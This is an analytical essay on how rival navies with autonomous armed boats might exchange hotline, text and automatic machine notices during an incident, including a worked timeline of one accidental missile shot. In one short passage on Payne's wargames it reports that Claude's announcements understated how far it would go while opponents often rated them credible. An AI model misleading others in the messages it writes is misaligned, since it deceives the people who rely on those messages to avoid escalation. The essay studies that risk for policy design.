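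Even honest markings could mislead. Operators have sometimes misunderstood the modes of their own systems, as the Patriot crew that shot down the US Navy jet in 2003 apparently did. A Red captain looking at a blue light through binoculars has much less information. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal.

### New lines and faster messages

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, as AsiaOne describes it, one country's defensive software responds to suspicious activity and the other side treats the response as an attack. Over the hotline, a government could report that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. "Under investigation" is the most valuable of these reports because a government can send it before it knows the cause. In the strait, Blue's ministry could not give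 an explanation until 05:10, but it could have sent "under investigation" at 02:50 or earlier.

Jiang also proposes a process for investigating incidents involving uncrewed equipment, possibly modelled on air accident investigations under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that built and operated the plane may take part. The aim is to prevent another crash rather than assign blame, and ICAO expects a preliminary report within 30 days. Under a similar process, Red and Blue engineers would examine the wreck of Red's boat together. That would not help at 02:16, but a government that had been through two such investigations might find a third claim of a malfunction easier to believe.

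Christian Ruhl's text hotline, in which duty officers acknowledge messages, addresses the delay caused by waiting for permission to reply. The sender would at least know that the message had arrived. Text also avoids interpreters and gives the receiver exact wording to pass on.

CATALINK is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or limiting conflict. Jiang would use it in extreme situations, such as nuclear strikes or a cyberattack that paralyses power and communications. It solves the problem of broken lines, which is a danger in a war that begins with attacks on satellites and cables. It wouldn't have helped in the 2023 balloon incident, when the line worked but the minister declined to use it.

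Other proposals prioritize regular contact over equipment. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings on a narrow subject, drawing on the existing US–Chinese talks about safety at sea. Those talks have survived for decades, though they have often turned into complaints about the other side's conduct. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say that the two capitals need "a habit of talking". Regular contact can't prove that a particular message is true, but an officer has more reason to believe a notice if earlier ones were accurate.

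None of these lines has a way to verify the messages sent over it. Lonergan points out that the incident channel Washington and Beijing announced in September also has no means of verification or enforcement. Sun proposes adding technical checks that could distinguish a real system failure from a hostile act, but doesn't say how they would work.

### Notices between machines

Machines could also send notices directly to each other. A Blue boat could broadcast that it had lost its steering, switched to automatic or launched a missile, and Red's ships would receive the notice within seconds. Civilian ships and aircraft have used such messages for years. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System, and airliners on a collision course exchange signals to coordinate which one climbs and which descends.

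A civilian air accident shows the danger of mixing machine notices with human ones. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their equipment instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The planes collided, and all 71 people aboard died. Aviation authorities then made clear that pilots should follow the machine. Navies would need a rule for which to follow when Red's software receives a fault notice and a Red officer hears something different by radio, but it is much less obvious that they should choose the machine.

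False messages are especially dangerous between rivals. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing close to Russia's naval base in Sevastopol, while a webcam showed both moored in Odesa. Someone had faked their position reports. Digital signatures would stop most such spoofing by letting Red confirm that a message came from one of Blue's boats. They would not stop Blue from lying, or a third party from sending false messages with the keys from a captured boat.

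Either side would be most tempted to deceive the other just before an attack. If Red's defences relaxed automatically whenever a Blue boat reported a fault, Blue could send fifty false reports and then attack with fifty boats. Red would therefore be wise to have each notice alert an officer, who would decide whether to relax the ship's defences. Waiting for that decision would remove much of the speed that made automatic notices attractive.

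Honest notices could also cause trouble if there were too many of them. If 400 boats each reported one minor fault every 100 days, Red would receive four notices a day, and its officers would soon stop reading them carefully. Routine test messages can also turn into alarms, as they did in June 1980 because of a faulty chip.

Notices to the other side about automated forces should probably come from fixed templates, not from a language model. In Payne's wargames, Claude's announcements were a minimum for how far it would go, not an accurate forecast, yet opponents rated it highly credible 51% of the time. An AI that writes messages while trying to win may also use them to understate how far it will go. A template that reports the time, position and mode leaves much less room for strategy.

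### One shot, three channels

Suppose a Blue boat in automatic mode mistakes a Red patrol ship for an attacker and fires one missile at 03:00 from 50 km away. It hits at 03:03. Four more armed Blue boats are nearby. At 03:06 Blue's fleet headquarters finds that nobody ordered the shot, and at 03:07 it tells all the boats to lock their weapons and turn back. Red's fleet commander will be ready at 03:20 to destroy the boats and the base that controls them.

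| Time | Voice call that leaders must approve | Text line with pre-approved messages | Automatic notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | Nothing | Nothing | Red's ship receives the launch time, position, heading and "automatic mode" |
| 03:03 | The missile hits without warning | The missile hits without warning | The crew has had almost three minutes to defend itself |
| 03:08 | Blue's ministry looks for its minister | Blue's duty officer sends: "Shot under investigation. Weapons locked. Boats withdrawing west." | The boats report that they have locked their weapons |
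| 03:09 | The minister is asleep | Red's duty officer acknowledges | Red's officers check the signatures |
| 03:15 | The minister asks who fired | Red's radar shows the boats about 10 km further west, as promised | Red's radar shows the boats leaving |
| 03:20 | Red attacks | Red's commander postpones the attack | Red's commander has data, but no word from any person |
| 03:50 | The minister approves a statement | The ministries start on an explanation | The ministries may still not have spoken |

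The voice call fails because it comes too late. Even a minister at her desk at 03:06 would have to find out what happened, approve a script and reach a counterpart willing to answer. Red can see Blue's boats leaving in this version as well, but without a message it can't tell whether Blue is backing off or clearing its own boats out of the way of a larger strike. Blue's voice may also be a fake, which is why Kahl wants the two countries to agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. The call is still the best of the three for anything the two sides have to negotiate, such as who may rescue the crew.

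The text line works here because Red can use its radar to check a message that would carry little weight on its own. The line fails if a message turns out to be wrong. If Red is jamming the link and one boat never receives the order, that boat may fire at 03:12, four minutes after Blue promised that its weapons were locked, and Red is unlikely to believe the next message. Blue's officer should therefore report only what the boats have confirmed. Red's duty officer must also be able to reach the fleet commander within eleven minutes. During the 2016 air strikes at Deir ez-Zor, a message that had reached the right headquarters took 27 minutes to get from one officer to another.

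The automatic notice is the only one that arrives before the missile. It is also fairly credible, because an attacker would not normally tell a ship where to aim its defences. Blue's admirals would therefore want a switch to turn the notices off before a real attack, and Red would know the switch existed. A clever attacker would leave them on for the first missile, sacrifice it, and use the confusion to launch twenty more.

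The notice also doesn't indicate what Blue will do next, because the boat doesn't have that information. It can report only what the software recognizes. This boat's software classified the patrol ship as an attacker, so it detected no fault to report. "Automatic mode" was the most helpful accurate message the boat could send.

In the original strait crisis, an automatic notice about Blue's shots would have made matters worse. It would have correctly reported that a human officer had approved both strikes, and Red would have concluded that Blue meant to attack. A notice from Red's boat at 02:10 that its steering had failed might have helped. But an attacking boat would have sent the same notice, and the Blue officer had ninety seconds to decide whether to believe it. A boat that can't steer can usually still stop, so if Red had programmed its boat to cut the engine as well, the officer could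 have watched it slow down.
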